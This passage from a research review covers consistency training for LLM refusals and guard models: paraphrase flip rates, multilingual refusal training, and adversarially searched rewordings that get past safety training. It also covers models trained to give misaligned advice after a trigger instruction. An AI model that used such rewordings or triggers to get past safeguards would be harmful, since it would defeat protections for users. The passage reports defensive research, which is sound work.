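| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 27.9% | 9.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 29.8% | 15.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 35.0% | 6.5% |

The asymmetry is worrying because a paraphrase could change a confident "unsafe" to "safe" for a third or more of the responses in that group. The averages call for some caution because they weight the three groups equally, regardless of size. Rates of exactly 50%, 75% and 60% suggest that the unsafe group was very small for some models.

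For training, Pinneri and Louizos chose one target score, t, for each set of n paraphrases and minimized the average distance from it:

L = (|p1 − t| + |p2 − t| + ... + |pn − t|) / n

The choice of t mattered. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.99. Their mean is 0.60, so training toward the mean would teach the model to classify all five as safe because of two high scores. The researchers instead choose t based on the skew of the scores. They use the 25th percentile (here, 0.35) if a few scores are unusually high, the 75th if a few are unusually low, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric.

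Training toward the mean usually gave the lowest flip rates, but it did so by raising scores. Some models no longer rated any response confidently unsafe, and accuracy on a separate set of human-labeled responses fell slightly. With the adjusted target, accuracy rose in five of the six models, for example from 72.5% to 74.5% for the larger Llama Guard.

The targets come from the model's own scores, so they contain its errors, as in consistency training for refusals. If a guard model gives most paraphrases of a harmful response a high score, the adjusted target is also high. A model can therefore be consistent but inaccurate. After training, ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest average flip rate of the six models, but it labeled only 49% of the test responses correctly, about as well as random guessing.

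Some of the paraphrases probably changed the original meaning. A small language model wrote them and then judged which ones preserved it. On a standard set of sentence pairs, people had rated only 64% of the pairs it accepted as very similar. Accepting only its most confident judgments raised this to 92%, but then it found less than 7% of the similar pairs. When a paraphrase changes the meaning, training on it teaches the kind of excessive invariance that made BERT miss antonyms.

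### Twelve European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) studied how refusal training in one language affects a model's behavior in others. They built RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer in the same language. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer.

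The researchers started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Those versions gave harmful answers to about 60% and 68% of the test requests, so almost any later refusal had to come from the new training. The table shows the share of harmful answers after training on different sets of languages. The high-resource languages were English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. They classed Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, though all six have far more text than Somali or Twi.

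| Training languages | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

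Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. Results from the 70B model support this, since after English-only training it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. However, the same training removed most of the harmful answers in every language. The twelve-language set was twelve times as large as the English one, so some of its advantage may come from the number of examples. A test with 2,889 examples spread over the twelve languages would separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more examples.

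The 8B model doesn't fit the conclusion, because it gave fewer harmful answers overall after English-only training (2.5%) than after training on all twelve languages (3.5%). This may be partly because English-only training often stopped it from replying in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model kept replying in the right language almost every time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers tested without further training, showed a more extreme version of the 8B model's pattern. It gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of requests, but nearly always refused with the same English sentence.

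Model size also made a difference before any of this training. The standard Llama models, with their refusals intact, gave harmful answers to about 2% of requests in the high-resource languages at both sizes. In the low-resource languages, the rate was 18.5% for the 8B model and 4.4% for the 70B model.

The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. These are some of the resulting rates of harmful answers:

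| Trained on | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| Spanish | 6.6% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 23.8% |
| Portuguese | 5.3% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 6.4% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Polish | 12.0% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 5.6% | 19.6% |
| Czech | 10.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 18.8% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 26.1% | 22.1% | 33.0% | 23.9% | 8.1% |

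Krasnodębska and colleagues find that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Polish and Czech. There is some evidence for this, since training in Portuguese made the model safer in Spanish than in Portuguese. But the training language mattered more than how closely it was related to the test language. Training in English produced fewer harmful answers in Polish than training in Polish did. After training in French, 13.4% of answers were harmful in Italian, a close relative, but only 1.4% in Slovenian.

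Small differences in these results may not mean much. When the researchers trained the 70B model on every language except English, it gave harmful answers to 8.3% of Polish requests, compared with 0.6% when English was included, even though both training sets contained the same Polish examples. Either the English examples greatly reduce harmful answers in Polish, or results vary by several percentage points between training runs.

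None of the training changed average scores on a multilingual knowledge test by more than about 0.3 points. That test does not measure over-refusal, which is a risk because every training example rewarded a refusal.

### Rewordings absent from training

Developers can't train on every wording, so the usefulness of these methods depends on how far the consistency extends beyond the wordings used in training. Irpan's team tested its models on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar alterations but reported only the combined results. The fall from 67.8% to 2.9% on Gemini therefore doesn't show how the model handled the unfamiliar ones.

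Han's team ran a harder test. For each system, they trained a second model to search for wordings that would get past that system. The second model got 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests from outside the training set. The result is a worst-case measure, because a system fails on a request if even one of the 40 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Before training | Output training | On-policy training |
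|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's summaries give different averages for output training, but the overall result is the same. Output training produced no failures for Qwen3 4B on the ordinary test, but the search then found a successful wording for about one request in six. On-policy training was far more resistant to the search, which is probably the best evidence that trained consistency can extend to wordings outside the training set.

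This result covers only one kind of wording, because the training prompts all had the same general style and the search started from examples of that style. Neither included translations or encodings. Zero failures among 83 requests is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5%, by the usual calculation for a test with no failures.

Gautam's team started with models that had learned to give bad advice mostly after a particular instruction from their training. With that instruction, 29% to 40% of their responses to a set of general questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. The team then trained the models to respond as if the instruction were absent, using at most 200 examples and only the instruction's original wording. Afterward, in models that had learned to give dangerous sports advice, paraphrases and indirect versions of the instruction led to misaligned responses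 at most 3% of the time. In models that had learned two other kinds of bad advice, one strongly worded general instruction still had a noticeable effect.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested guard models on styles that the training had not used, such as legal language, Shakespearean English and pirate talk. After training, confidently unsafe ratings flipped less often in all six models. Confidently safe ratings flipped less often in three models and more often in the other three. In the larger Granite Guardian, the rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%, although ordinary paraphrases had flipped only 0.06% of that model's confidently safe ratings before training. A guard model can therefore look almost perfectly stable on ordinary paraphrases but be very unstable in an unusual style, and training on ordinary paraphrases does not reliably fix this.

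The 70B model became much safer in the six low-resource languages even when training left them out, and safer still when training included them. The change was largest in Slovenian, where the model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests after English-only training, 11.1% after training on the six high-resource languages and 1.5% after training on all twelve. Training the safety pathways that languages share also reduced harmful answers in languages left out of training.

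In most of these experiments, the learned consistency extended well beyond the training examples, though it usually weakened as inputs became less similar to them. It is hard to predict without testing which inputs will count as similar. For example, consistency transferred better between French and Slovenian than between French and Italian.

### Learned symmetry in physics

Physicists and chemists also choose between building in an invariance and training for it, but they know exactly which invariance they want. A molecule's energy, for example, stays the same when the molecule rotates. Designers once built this property into most networks that predict such quantities. More recently, some have trained ordinary networks on randomly rotated copies of the data instead, because ordinary networks are faster and can represent more functions. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structure, relaxed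 the strict symmetry of earlier versions.

Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measured how well one such network had learned its symmetry. For a quantity that should not change, such as energy, their measure is the standard deviation of the network's predictions over all rotations g of a structure x:

A(x) = √(average of f(gx)² − (average of f(gx))²)

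If a network predicts energies of 9.9, 10.1, 9.9 and 10.1 for four orientations, the average is 10 and A is 0.1. If the true energy is 11, the network is wrong by about 1, and only about a tenth of that error comes from orientation.

The real network did about that well. The median ratio of the symmetry error to the total error was 10% for energy, 31% for the forces on atoms and 26% for stress. Forces and stress are harder because they have to rotate with the structure. Training brought this network close enough to the symmetry that inconsistency was a minor source of error, especially for energy. The researchers also learned from the measurements where small design changes would help. If the remaining inconsistency matters, users can remove it by averaging predictions over rotations.

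This success depends on how much the researchers knew about the symmetry. They could produce any rotation of any structure, and they knew that rotating it would not change its energy. Rotations also form a limited, continuous family, so every rotation lies close to some point on a fixed grid of orientations. Training on random rotations therefore covers the whole family, and the measure A tests all of it.

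A developer could calculate the same number for refusals by replacing f with the model's probability of refusing and rotations with paraphrases. But as in any test of rewordings, the result would depend on which paraphrases the developer chose, and paraphrases don't form a group that would define the full set to sample from. Domina and colleagues note a milder form of this problem in physics, where some exact symmetry groups, such as the one in the theory of relativity, are unlimited in extent and have no uniform average, so researchers would have to choose which transformations to sample.

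A small average inconsistency is also less reassuring for refusals than for predictions of a molecule's energy. It can flip a close decision about whether to refuse, and some users search for the wording that gets an answer, whereas nobody searches for the molecular orientation that produces the largest error.
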